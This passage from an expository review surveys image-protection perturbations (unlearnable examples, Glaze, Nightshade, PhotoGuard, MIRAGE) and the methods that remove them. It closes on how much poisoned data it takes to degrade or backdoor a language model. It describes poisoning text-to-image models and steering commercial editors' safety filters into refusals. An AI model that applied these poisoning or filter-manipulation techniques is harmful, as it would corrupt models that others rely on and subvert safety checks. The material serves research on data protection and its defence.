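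Noise with the opposite aim can have the same effect. Suppose the protector alters every dog photo until a trained network classifies it as a cat, but keeps the label "dog". A new network trained on these photos learns to associate the faint patterns typical of cats with the label "dog". It then labels ordinary photos of cats "dog" because they contain those patterns. This would explain how accuracy can fall below the 10 per cent expected from guessing. In their relabelling experiment, Ilyas and colleagues also used altered photos, but they changed the labels to match the noise.

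A network that makes systematic mistakes has still learned something. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, took networks trained on protected photos and replaced the last layer with one trained on 5,000 unaltered photos. With error-maximising noise, accuracy rose to 69.99 per cent, compared with 35.97 per cent for a network with random values whose last layer was trained the same way. The network had evidently learned a good deal from the protected photos that an operator with some clean data could use. Error-minimising noise gave better protection by this measure, at 39.56 per cent, and the version with shared patterns left the network slightly worse than the random one.

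### Can a straight line separate the noise?

Yu and colleagues found that noise calculated separately for each photo has an explicit connection with the label, contrary to what Huang and colleagues thought. Yu's team subtracted the original photos from the altered ones to isolate the noise, then trained a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixels, to predict the labels from it. The classifier got between 91.5 and 100 per cent right for every method they tried, including error-minimising and error-maximising noise, but only 49.9 per cent for the original photos.

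They then checked whether such noise was enough on its own. They generated random points around the corners of a many-dimensional cube, one corner for each category, and turned each point into a faint pattern of 8-by-8-pixel squares. This took less than three seconds and needed no surrogate network, while the error-minimising noise took about an hour. A network trained on photos with these patterns classified 13.54 per cent of ordinary photos correctly. The squares mattered because patterns that varied from pixel to pixel stopped working when the operator cropped and flipped the training photos, as most operators do.

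Linear patterns are enough to make data useless for training, but they aren't necessary. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested autoregressive noise, in which a formula generates each value from the neighbouring ones. A linear classifier predicted only 39.58 per cent of the labels from this noise, fewer than it predicted from the photos alone. Networks trained on the protected photos still classified only 13.77 per cent of ordinary photos correctly. A small two-layer network can tell these patterns apart, so the shortcut account seems right in a looser form, in which the noise has to be easier to learn than the objects.

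### How an operator gets the data back

A pattern simple enough for a model to learn quickly is often simple to remove. The model would also get nearly every training photo right and four out of five ordinary photos wrong, so its operator would probably notice the problem and could then try one remedy after another.

*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) tested two ordinary image edits, converting photos to greyscale and compressing them as JPEG files, against 12 protection methods and found all 12 vulnerable. Greyscale worked almost perfectly against error-minimising noise, probably because much of that noise consists of slight differences in colour. JPEG compression discards fine detail, including some of the noise.

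Sandoval-Segura and colleagues removed the pattern more directly. If an operator knew the pattern $p$ in the example with cats and dogs, it could measure how much of $p$ each photo contains and subtract exactly that amount:

$$x_{\text{clean}} = x-\frac{p\cdot x}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,p .$$

Removing the direction $p$ from every photo would give each one a score of zero and eliminate the shortcut. An operator doesn't know $p$, but it can train a linear classifier on the protected photos and remove the directions given by the classifier's weights, which look much like the pattern. For CIFAR-10, this removes ten directions from images made up of 3,072 numbers, so the photos lose very little.

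The table shows accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photos after training on photos with error-minimising noise.

| What the operator does | Without it | With it | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blends pairs of training photos | 19.93% | 58.51% | Huang and colleagues |
| Converts photos to greyscale | 21.05% | 93.01% | *Image Shortcut Squeezing* |
| Compresses photos as JPEGs | 21.05% | 81.50% | *Image Shortcut Squeezing* |
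| Uses adversarial training | 21.05% | 84.80% | *Image Shortcut Squeezing* |
| Removes linear patterns (separate noise for each photo) | 24.56% | 65.17% | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues |
| Removes linear patterns (one pattern per category) | 14.49% | 89.98% | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues |

Adversarial training works against protective noise because it changes each pixel by about as much as the noise does, so a network can't rely on a pattern that faint. Huang and colleagues already knew of this weakness. When they made their noise three times as strong, a network trained this way still reached 79 per cent accuracy.

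*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) tried to fix it by calculating the noise against an operator who uses adversarial training. The formula gains a third layer, which looks for the change that would increase the error most after the protector has added the noise:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\;\max_{\delta'}\; L(\theta,\,x+\delta+\delta',\,y)\Big].$$

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues later defeated this fix by changing some settings of the adversarial training. Their models reached 87.07 per cent accuracy when trained on the protected data, about the same as the same training achieves on unaltered photos.

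No single remedy defeats every method of protection. One method changes a single pixel drastically, at the same position in every photo of a category. Adversarial training against small changes left accuracy at only 11.77 per cent, but removing linear patterns restored it to 87.94 per cent. Neither remedy raised accuracy above 40 per cent when the protector combined the altered pixel with error-minimising noise. Combining different kinds of noise may therefore give some protection, although a drastically changed pixel is also easier to see.

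### Networks that already know what to look for

The early tests nearly all used networks that started from random values. Many developers instead start with a network pretrained on a large collection such as ImageNet and continue training it on their own photos. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, found that this alone undoes much of the protection. A network pretrained on ImageNet reached 61.82 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on photos with error-minimising noise, compared with 84.10 per cent for unaltered photos. Three of the other five protection methods they compared protected the photos even less, with one leaving accuracy at 82.72 per cent.

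A pretrained network already responds to shapes and textures, so the objects may be as easy for it to learn as the noise. When Li, Xu and colleagues replaced its layers one by one with random ones, accuracy fell steadily.

The operator can also freeze the early layers, leaving their pretrained values unchanged. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested this against error-minimising noise. A network trained from scratch reached 18.47 per cent accuracy, while a pretrained one with its first two blocks of layers frozen reached 64.93 per cent. For autoregressive noise, accuracy rose from 13.91 to 79.27 per cent. They attribute the difference to pretrained early layers responding mainly to broad, gradual changes in brightness, which make up most of a natural image. Protective noise is relatively strong in finer detail, so very little of it reaches the layers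 that are still learning.

This is a problem for people trying to protect their photos, because an operator might do all this just to save time and money, without knowing that any of the photos were protected.

### When only some of the photos are protected

In the cases so far, every training photo has been protected, which might happen if a hospital or a company altered its whole collection before publishing it. But someone who posts photos online controls only a tiny share of what an operator collects. Huang and colleagues tested mixtures of protected and unprotected photos by adding separate noise to each photo in part of the CIFAR-10 training set. For comparison, they also trained networks on the unprotected part alone.

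| Share of photos protected | Trained on the unprotected photos only | Trained on all the photos |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.75% | 94.38% |
| 40% | 92.56% | 93.10% |
| 60% | 89.77% | 91.90% |
| 80% | 84.30% | 86.85% |
| 100% | – | 19.93% |

With 80 per cent of the photos protected, the network still got 86.85 per cent of ordinary photos right. The shortcut works for the protected photos, but the network has to learn what the objects look like to classify the others, and the 10,000 unprotected photos were enough for that.

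The 40,000 protected photos raised accuracy by only 2.55 percentage points. Error-minimising noise therefore largely worked if the protector only wanted to keep her data from contributing to the model, but it failed if she wanted to make the model useless.

The result is different again when someone protects a whole category. After Huang and colleagues added noise to all the bird photos and no others, the network misclassified most ordinary birds, while the other categories were hardly affected. They also tried this with faces, protecting every training photo of 50 of the 10,575 people in a collection. The trained model named those 50 correctly in 16 per cent of new photos and everyone else in 86 per cent. A person who wanted this kind of privacy would need all her photos in the training set to carry the noise. If the set also includes a friend's unaltered pictures of her, labelled with her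 name, the network can learn her face from them.

A face recognition system can also add someone to its database without having trained on their photos. In the same experiment, the model could still judge well whether two photos showed the same person, even for the 50 protected people. Huang and colleagues point out that about 2,600 unprotected people are enough to train a good feature extractor. The model failed at this task only when they protected the entire collection. Its score was then 0.5321 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.9975 after training on unaltered photos.

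The noise is also calculated for particular labels. A pattern tied to a woman's name gives a network no obvious shortcut for learning something else from her photos, such as whether she is smiling.

### What a certificate covers

All these results come from experiments, so a better training method could overturn them. Some researchers have therefore looked for guarantees. Wang and colleagues describe a method called Provably Unlearnable Examples, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, that gives a certified upper limit on the accuracy a model can reach after training on protected data. It uses parametric smoothing, which adds random noise to a network's parameters and calculates how accurate the resulting networks could be.

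A limit calculated this way applies to networks whose values are close to those of the network the protector examined. Within that range, it is stronger than a test result because it covers networks nobody has tried. But an operator who converts the photos to greyscale or starts from a pretrained model may end up with a very different network, to which the limit would not apply. This guarantee is much narrower than that of local differential privacy, which holds for any algorithm.

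### Making the categories overlap

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, take a different approach, aimed especially at mixtures of protected and unprotected data. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given kind of data:

$$\beta=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,1-\max_c\,p(c\mid x)\,\big].$$

Here $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that a photo $x$ belongs to category $c$. If 70 per cent of the photos that look a certain way show cats and 30 per cent show dogs, the best possible answer is "cat", which is wrong 30 per cent of the time.

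Nobody knows these probabilities for real photos, so the method estimates them from each photo's neighbours in a network's embedding space, giving closer neighbours more weight. It then changes the pixels in small steps to increase the estimated error, which moves photos of different categories closer together. On CIFAR-10, the estimated error rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453.

A network trained entirely on these photos got 28.12 per cent of ordinary photos right, so the method is weaker than Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise when every photo is protected. It worked much better when only half were protected. A network trained on just the unprotected half got 91.16 per cent right, and adding the protected half lowered this to 69.68 per cent. With error-minimising noise, adding the protected half raised it to 92.51 per cent. An operator who could identify the new method's photos would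 therefore get a more accurate network by discarding them, which is what many protectors want.

The theorem is weaker than the word "provably" in the title suggests. Zhang, Sun and colleagues prove that, with a smooth measure of similarity and small enough steps, the *estimated* Bayes error of the altered photos won't be lower than before. This doesn't limit how well a trained model will do on ordinary photos. Two results already described show that a training set's Bayes error can be a poor guide to the trained model's accuracy. If someone flips a quarter of the labels in a two-category training set at random, the Bayes error of that set is at least 25 per cent, but a network with enough data can still learn the right rule. Error-minimising noise makes the training photos very easy to classify, but a network trained on them is nearly useless.

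The estimate also depends on one network's embeddings, and photos that overlap in those might be easy to separate in another network's. The noise did transfer to four other network designs, whose accuracy was between 18.14 and 30.54 per cent. The tests included only one adaptive operator, who used adversarial training and reached 74.5 per cent. Some of the remaining loss comes from adversarial training itself, which reached only 87.16 per cent in the tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues when the training photos were unaltered. Greyscale, compression and pretrained networks would be the obvious things to try next.

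### Protection designed for pretrained models

Li, Xu and colleagues proposed a method called BAIT to deal with pretrained networks. Error-minimising noise only has to support the correct label, and a pretrained network can often find that label without it. BAIT calculates patterns that have to overrule the picture:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta^*,\,x^i+\delta^j,\,y^j)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\,x^i+\delta^i,\,y^i)\big].$$

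The letters $i$ and $j$ stand for two different categories, such as dog and cat. On the right, the surrogate trains normally on dog photos with the dog pattern and cat photos with the cat pattern. On the left, the program adjusts the cat pattern until the surrogate labels a *dog* photo carrying that pattern as "cat". The program starts with wrong categories that the network easily confuses with the right one and works up to the least similar. In the published data, each photo carries the pattern that matches its true label.

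BAIT lowered a pretrained network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 14.40 per cent, compared with 61.82 per cent for error-minimising noise. Using a pretrained surrogate to generate error-minimising noise hardly helped, so the improvement comes from BAIT's new objective. BAIT also worked on networks pretrained on other datasets, lowering their CIFAR-10 accuracy to between 9.75 and 20.58 per cent.

BAIT has no mathematical guarantee, but Li, Xu and colleagues tested it against several countermeasures. Blending training photos or cutting pieces out of them raised the model's accuracy to at most 21.08 per cent. Moderate JPEG compression also had little effect, but the strongest setting raised accuracy to 68.08 per cent, close to the 73.95 per cent that unaltered photos gave at the same setting. The researchers still consider BAIT very resistant to compression, because the strongest setting visibly damages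 the pictures. That seems too generous, since an operator who only wants to train a model doesn't need the pictures to look good. BAIT also gives all the photos in a category the same pattern, and in earlier tests this kind of protection was the easiest to defeat by removing linear patterns.

Wang and colleagues found that noise calculated for one set of pretrained values gives weaker protection when the operator's network starts from different values. In their tests, the network's accuracy was 28 per cent when it started from the same values as the surrogate and at least 45 per cent when it started from others. Their method therefore adds a condition when calculating the noise: the surrogate's early layers must produce outputs for the altered photo similar to those a pretrained network produces for the original. The noise is then meant to pass through frozen early layers as if it were part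 of the picture and take effect only deeper in the network. This is aimed at one known way of defeating the protection, but after the protector has published the photos, an operator can still choose which pretrained model to use and how to process them.

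## Can artists stop image generators from copying their work?

People also fine-tune pretrained models to copy an artist's style. A Reddit user did this with the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert and published the resulting model, as Shan, Cryan and colleagues recount in *Glaze* (2023). Anyone who downloaded it could make pictures that looked like hers.

### How a generator learns one artist's style

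A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion, a free and widely used generator, has an encoder that compresses each picture into an embedding. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from these embeddings with the help of captions, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. In each training step, the program adds noise $z$ to a picture's embedding, and the network $h_\theta$ estimates that noise from the noisy embedding $e_{\text{noisy}}$ and the caption $c$. Training reduces the error of the estimate:

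$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert z-h_\theta(e_{\text{noisy}},\,c)\rVert^2\big].$$

After training on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, the network can turn pure noise into a picture that fits a caption.

Someone who wants to copy an artist can continue this training with as few as 20 of her pictures. Shan and colleagues had a program caption each picture, then added the artist's name to the caption, as in "mountain range by Vincent van Gogh". The model can already draw mountains, so it mostly has to learn the style, which it links to the name. This fine-tuning takes about 18 minutes on an inexpensive graphics card. Afterwards the model can draw subjects the artist never painted, in something close to her style.

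### How Glaze shifts the style

Glaze is a free program that adds a cloak to a picture before the artist publishes it. Shan and colleagues first tried the face cloaks Fawkes and LowKey on artworks and found that they worked poorly. A generator's embedding has to contain everything needed to redraw the picture, including objects, positions and colours. A cloak that simply pushes the embedding away from the original uses up most of its small permitted change on things unrelated to style. Glaze avoids this in three steps:

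1. It compares the average embedding of the artist's pictures with those of up to 1,119 other styles. It then picks one at random from those that are fairly far away, between the 50th and 75th percentiles of distance.
2. An image model repaints the artist's picture in the chosen style, keeping the subject and layout the same.
3. The program changes the pixels of the original slightly until its embedding is close to that of the repainted version.

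The last step solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\lVert \Phi(\Omega(x,T))-\Phi(x+\delta)\rVert^2+\alpha\,\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(\delta)-p,\;0\big).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the encoder, $\Omega(x,T)$ is the picture $x$ repainted in style $T$, and $\delta$ is the perturbation. The second part penalises visible change above a limit $p$, measured as in LowKey.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for the subject and one for the style. The original picture is at (3, 1) and the repainted version is at (3, 9). They differ only in style, so Glaze uses the whole perturbation to change the style and might reach (3, 4). A model fine-tuned on 20 such pictures would link the artist's name to a style of about 4, a blend of her style and the repainted one. Real embeddings don't separate subject and style this cleanly, which is why Glaze needs the repainted picture as a guide.

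Shan and colleagues asked artists to compare original works with imitations and judge whether the protection had succeeded. The artists judged it successful in 93.3 per cent of ratings when Glaze was used at its usual strength, compared with 4.6 per cent without Glaze. The figure was still 87.2 per cent when only a quarter of the pictures used for fine-tuning were protected. It was at least 85.3 per cent when the operator tried to remove the cloak by compressing the pictures or adding noise and then repaired the resulting imitations.

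These ratings counted an ugly imitation as a success for Glaze. That is reasonable, since a bad copy is unlikely to win customers, but the compression itself may have caused some of the failed imitations.

The researchers also thought Glaze should last longer than face cloaks, because a generator's output changes with any shift in the embedding. Even a weakened style cloak could therefore leave the imitation slightly wrong. A weakened face cloak may have no effect at all, because the system either matches the right person or doesn't.

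### How Nightshade teaches the wrong word

Glaze works best when most of the pictures in a small fine-tuning set carry its cloak. Nightshade, from the same laboratory, is meant to damage the general model that everyone uses. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argue in *Nightshade* that this takes fewer pictures than people assumed, because even a very large training set contains relatively few examples of any one thing. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92 per cent of the nouns each appear with fewer than 240,000 pictures.

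To make a model draw cats when someone asks for dogs, the program first uses a generator to produce typical pictures of cats. It then takes ordinary captioned photos of dogs and alters each one until its embedding is close to that of a cat picture. A person still sees a dog with a correct caption, but a model trained on the pair learns to connect "dog" with the features of a cat. Each altered photo has more influence than an ordinary one because the altered photos all shift the model in the same direction, while ordinary dog photos vary so much that their effects partly cancel.

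Putting dog captions on cat pictures also works, but it takes 500 to 1,000 examples and an operator can easily find the mismatches. Nightshade succeeded 70 to 80 per cent of the time with 50 altered pictures and more than 84 per cent with 200. With about 100, the models clearly drew the wrong thing. The damage also spread to related terms, so poisoning "dog" spoiled "puppy" and "husky", and poisoning "fantasy art" spoiled requests for the fantasy painter Michael Whelan.

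The figure of 100 comes from experiments that used far less data than a large company would. Shan and colleagues trained one model from scratch on a million pictures and updated three existing models with 100,000 new ones each. In the model trained from scratch, the number of altered pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of clean ones, averaging 2 per cent of those related to the targeted word. About 624,000 pictures in LAION-Aesthetic relate to "dragon". If the same proportion held for a model trained on the whole collection, spoiling that word would take about 12,500 altered pictures. A few hundred artists could supply that many, but one artist couldn't easily do it alone.

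The researchers also made a model almost useless for any request by poisoning 250 words with 100 altered pictures each. These 25,000 pictures were added to 100,000 clean ones and made up a fifth of the update.

In tests of several filters, one that checked whether captions matched their pictures found 47 per cent of the pictures altered with Nightshade but wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the clean ones. Replacing all the captions with automatic ones lowered Nightshade's success rate by less than 6 percentage points, because the captioning program still labelled the altered dog pictures as dogs.

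### Blocking edits instead of training

Some misuse requires no training, because a person can upload someone else's photo to an image editor and describe the change they want. Hadi Salman and colleagues designed PhotoGuard against this in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023). Its simpler version perturbs the photo so that the editor's encoder $\Phi$ gives it the embedding of something else, such as a plain grey image:

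$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\lVert \Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x_{\text{grey}})\rVert^2 .$$

The editor then works from an embedding that contains little information about the photo, and the result looks unrealistic. Another version, which needs more computation, calculates the perturbation using the whole editing process, not just the encoder.

PhotoGuard's perturbation is an adversarial example, while Glaze and Nightshade poison training data. PhotoGuard can protect a single photo even if no others are altered, but the perturbation has to work when someone edits the photo, and they may use a model that PhotoGuard's designers never tested.

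### A user study with stronger imitators

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. For each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 18 protected pictures and generated new pictures for ten prompts. Paid online workers compared each result with one from a model fine-tuned on the same artist's unprotected pictures. The workers would prefer the imitation from protected art half the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

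Glaze's original tests implied a figure of at most 10 per cent. Hönig and colleagues got 30 per cent without trying to remove the cloak. They used a common fine-tuning program that differed from the Glaze team's in a few settings, which was enough to weaken the protection considerably.

They then tried four ways of removing the perturbations. The most effective was noisy upscaling, a form of purification that adds noise to a picture and then redraws it with a model normally used to enlarge pictures. Glaze's developers had tested a similar method that used compression instead of noise, and found that their cloak survived. With noisy upscaling, the median figure across artists was at least 40 per cent for every tool.

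A rate of 40 per cent means people still preferred the imitation from unprotected art somewhat more often, so a little of the protection remained. Hönig and colleagues describe their best results as indistinguishable from imitations of unprotected art, but this relies on choosing the best of four methods for each picture. Picking the best of four attempts gives an advantage over a single attempt even if all the methods are equally good. The comparison is still realistic, because a real imitator can also try several methods and keep the best result.

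The protection varied a lot between artists. It held up best for those whose style the model copied badly even from unprotected pictures, and an artist cannot check whether she is one of them.

Most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached didn't want to take part in a study that might expose weaknesses in these tools. The Glaze team had pointed out that online workers may know little about art. Hönig and colleagues answer that such people may be the artists' customers, which seems a fair reply when the concern is lost income.

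The Glaze team had also criticised an earlier removal method, IMPRESS, for working poorly on artists the generator didn't already know. Noisy upscaling doesn't have this weakness. It averaged 43.5 per cent for contemporary artists and 42.2 per cent for historical ones.

After Hönig and colleagues shared their results, the Glaze team released version 2.1, which protects against the specific methods in the study. As with face cloaks, an update can't protect pictures that other people have already copied. When they introduced Glaze in 2023, the developers warned that a future countermeasure might overcome any cloak, and they described the tool as a first step while artists waited for legal protection.

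### Detecting and removing the perturbations

Anyone can download the protection programs and use them to make examples of protected pictures. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a network on such examples to recognise a perturbation, estimate it and subtract it. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes LightShed's success to the perturbations being simpler and more regular than the pictures they protect.

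According to the University of Cambridge, where Foerster works, LightShed detected pictures protected by Nightshade with 99.98 per cent accuracy. The university also says LightShed "effectively removed" the protection, but gives no success rate for removal. Detection alone might suit many artists, because a company could then leave the protected pictures out of its training data, which Shan and colleagues had described as a good outcome for Nightshade. But reliable removal would let the company train on the pictures anyway.

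LightShed needs a network trained for the purpose, but by 2026 ordinary image-editing models could do a similar job. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need ...*, tested this in eight case studies covering six protections, without adapting the models to any of them. The table shows the results for the model that best combined removal with picture quality.

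| Protection | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable, against face manipulation | Reconstructed faces that match the real person | 0% | 77.8% |
| Mist, against style copying | Imitations with Van Gogh among a classifier's top three guesses | 1.3% | 74.6% |
| SIREN, for tracing use in training | Generated pictures traced to protected data | 100% | 1.6% |
| PRC, a watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 25.8% |
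| Tree-Ring, a watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 68.1% |
| VINE, a watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 87.8% |

Of the six protections tested, only Mist is meant to stop style copying, and neither Glaze nor Nightshade was included. The Van Gogh test used only 19 pictures, by a painter whose work every generator has learned well. Still, the same simple approach weakened protections that work in quite different ways, and newer models generally did better than older ones.

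Three of the case studies examined Mist, including a user study that compared several ways of removing it from photos of cats. Participants judged pictures made from photos cleaned with OpenAI's GPT-4o to be better than those made from photos cleaned with LightShed or noisy upscaling, and often better than those made from photos that had never been protected. LightShed did so badly that Pleimling and colleagues concluded it had failed to remove Mist.

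That conclusion is less certain than it sounds. Participants showed no significant preference between pictures made from unprotected photos and those made from photos with Mist's perturbation still present. With roughly 20 pairs per comparison, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. But if Mist alone did little visible harm, LightShed may have scored badly because LightShed itself damaged the pictures.

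Tools that protect voices face the same difficulty. AntiFake, which Zhiyuan Yu and colleagues presented in 2023, perturbs a recording so that voice-cloning software produces speech that doesn't sound like the speaker. They reported a protection rate above 95 per cent across five speech synthesisers, including ones that AntiFake had not used as surrogates, which shows that its perturbations transfer well. *De-AntiFake* (2025), by Wei Fan and colleagues, tested protections of this kind against operators who clean the recording first. Existing cleaning methods removed much of the perturbation but left distortions that made the cloned voices worse. The paper's new method, which also uses the sequence of speech sounds to restore the recording, overcame the protections more successfully.

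### Protections designed to survive cleaning

In *BlurGuard*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) tried to make protective noise that is hard to remove as well as hard to see. Most protective noise is easy to remove because it is unusually strong in fine detail. BlurGuard divides the picture into regions, such as sky and grass, and blurs the noise in each by a different amount. It sets the amounts so that the protected picture has about the same mix of fine and coarse detail as the original.

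The researchers tried seven cleaning methods on every picture and used the score from whichever method left the least protection. The scores below measure how much edits of the protected pictures differ from edits of the originals, so a higher score means stronger protection.

| Protection | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 255.6 | 98.3 | 38.5% |
| Mist | 233.7 | 91.0 | 38.9% |
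| PhotoGuard | 202.0 | 92.2 | 45.6% |
| SDS | 189.0 | 91.5 | 48.4% |
| BlurGuard | 116.2 | 107.9 | 92.9% |

BlurGuard keeps a far larger share of its effect after cleaning than the other methods, but its effect is much weaker to begin with. After cleaning, its score is only about 10 per cent higher than the next best method's. Its advantage was larger when the editor replaced part of a photo. It also grew when Kim and colleagues applied the same blurring to Mist's noise. The blurred noise scored 137.9 after cleaning, about 50 per cent higher than Mist alone.

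These tests mostly used the model for which the researchers had calculated the noise. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, March 2026) examined what happens when the operator uses a different one. An adversarial example that doesn't transfer to another classifier has no effect on that classifier, but an image editor that the noise doesn't affect also removes the noise, because it redraws the picture. The new picture looks normal, and the operator can put it into any other editor, including the one that the protection was designed to stop.

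They tested this on 2,100 editing tasks and six protections, including PhotoGuard and Mist, using a cleaning model with a different design from the protectors' surrogate. Cleaning the protected pictures before editing them brought the results much closer to edits of the unprotected originals, reducing the average squared difference by roughly half to three-quarters. The cleaning model was trained for that task, so the result doesn't show how much protection an ordinary change of editor would remove. But Zhao and colleagues point out that people who have never heard of these protections may weaken them just by choosing another editor.

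This mismatch occurs with commercial editors. In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) calculated PhotoGuard and BlurGuard perturbations on a free editing model, then submitted the protected pictures to editors from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The protections spoiled edits on the free model but were ineffective on all three commercial ones.

Their own method, MIRAGE, targets the safety filter that checks each picture before the editor changes it. It moves the picture's embedding towards those of forbidden material, such as sexually explicit images, so that the service refuses to edit it, whatever the user asks for. In June 2026, the three services refused to edit more than 88 per cent of the protected pictures. They still refused most of them after ordinary processing such as compression or cropping.

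Undoing the perturbation with public models lowered the refusal rate to 12.5 per cent on two of the services, but it changed the faces so much that an AI judge classified them as different people. MIRAGE can't stop someone who edits the picture on their own computer, and it isn't designed to prevent training. A similar filter on a social network could also misclassify the owner's harmless portrait as pornography.

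### Does imperfect protection raise costs?

PhotoGuard's developers accept that nobody can eliminate malicious editing, and they want to make it more expensive. Shan and colleagues make a similar argument in *Nightshade* about companies that ignore artists' requests not to train on their work. Such a company would have to check millions or billions of pictures for poison, or risk going back to an earlier version of its model. If this cost enough, the company might prefer to buy a licence.

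The cost argument is stronger for companies than for individual imitators. If checking and cleaning a picture cost a tenth of a cent, a company would pay $600,000 to process 600 million pictures, about as much as it cost to train the first version of Stable Diffusion. Someone copying one artist from 20 pictures would pay two cents. Glaze is meant to stop individual imitators, and that cost would hardly deter them once cleaning tools are easy to use. For companies, the cost will probably fall as image models become cheaper, and many already process their training pictures for other reasons.

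Protection also has drawbacks for artists. In 2023, Glaze took about seven minutes per picture on an ordinary processor, and its changes could be visible. Hönig and colleagues also worry that artists who trust it will publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. This is plausible, because 53 per cent of the artists in the Glaze survey who posted work online expected to remove some of it or post less. For an artist who depends on her website for commissions, though, staying offline may be worse than risking imitation.

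### Adoption and effects on commercial generators

Artists took up these tools quickly. Glaze had more than 740,000 downloads by June 2023, three months after its release, and Nightshade had 250,000 in its first five days. By June 2025, the two together had almost nine million, according to the University of Cambridge. In the Glaze survey of 1,156 people from the art community, over 92 per cent were willing to post pictures with the usual amount of perturbation. The researchers recruited respondents through artists' organisations and networks, so they were probably more worried about imitation than most artists.

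Download counts don't show how many people use a program regularly, how many protected pictures are online, or whether the protection works. One person may download several versions or use a single copy to protect a thousand pictures.

Shan and colleagues measured Glaze's effect on a commercial service by uploading protected pictures to scenario.gg, which fine-tuned a model on them using an undisclosed method. Artists rated the protection successful in at least 92.1 per cent of cases, compared with about 7 per cent for unprotected pictures. This is good evidence that Glaze worked on one company's system in 2023, when the company wasn't trying to remove the cloak.

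Nightshade's published tests all used models that the researchers had trained or updated themselves, so they don't show that it has damaged any company's generator. To measure such damage, someone would have to know how many altered pictures a company had collected and kept, and compare its model with one trained without them. A poisoned model in the Nightshade study generated a dog with six legs, but generators also make mistakes like that without poison, so strange output isn't enough to show damage.

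## How much poisoned data does it take to change a model?

The amount depends on what the protector wants to change. Making a language model worse at everything requires poisoning a large share of its training data. Changing what it associates with one word takes much less, because only the examples that involve the word matter. A backdoor, which is a response the model gives only when its input contains a certain trigger, may take a few hundred poisoned documents.

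### Making a model less accurate in general

In 1993, Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved a limit on how much deliberately false data any learning program can withstand. No program can guarantee an error rate below $\varepsilon$ once the share of malicious examples reaches

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

For an error rate of 5 per cent, the limit is $0.05/1.05$, or about 4.76 per cent.

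To see why, suppose a shop wants to learn from people's purchases which customers are parents. It knows that 95 per cent of parents buy nappies and 95 per cent of non-parents buy wine. The remaining parents all buy the same product, either a certain tea or a certain soap, and the remaining non-parents all buy the other, but the shop doesn't know which group buys which. It collects 2,000 true records from parents, of whom 1,900 bought nappies and 100 bought tea, and 2,000 true records from non-parents, of whom 1,900 bought wine and 100 bought soap.

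A protector now adds 100 false records of parents buying soap and 100 of non-parents buying tea. Tea and soap each appear 100 times under each label, so the shop can't tell from the data which product parents really buy. If it guesses wrong, it misclassifies 5 per cent of parents and 5 per cent of non-parents. The 200 false records make up 4.76 per cent of the total, and collecting more data in the same proportions wouldn't help.

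This is a worst case, because Kearns and Li assume that whoever chooses the false examples knows the correct rule, how common each kind of example is and the current state of the learning program. This person also has unlimited computing power and can put any label on any example. The learner also has to succeed on every possible mix of data, including awkward ones like the shop's. A model trained on ordinary data might therefore tolerate a larger share of false examples.

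The limit applies to the best possible learner, so a particular training method could also fail well below it. Kearns and Li showed that picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples works if the malicious share is below $\varepsilon/4$ and there is enough data. For a 5 per cent error rate, that threshold is 1.25 per cent of the examples. However, finding this rule can take an impractical amount of computing.

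The limit is far stricter than the one for random label noise, which a learner with enough data can overcome as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) accordingly calls random flips "benign" noise and deliberately chosen errors "adversarial" noise.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured general damage in language models. They trained models on partly corrupted text and compared each with a matching model trained on clean text. Their measure was perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next word. The relative increase in perplexity, $\Delta$, roughly followed a power of the corrupted share $r$:

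$$\Delta \approx C\,r^{a}.$$

The exponent $a$ determines how much a small share matters. Cutting the corrupted share from 10 per cent to 1 per cent makes the damage 100 times smaller if $a$ is 2, 10 times smaller if it is 1, and only about three times smaller if it is 0.5.

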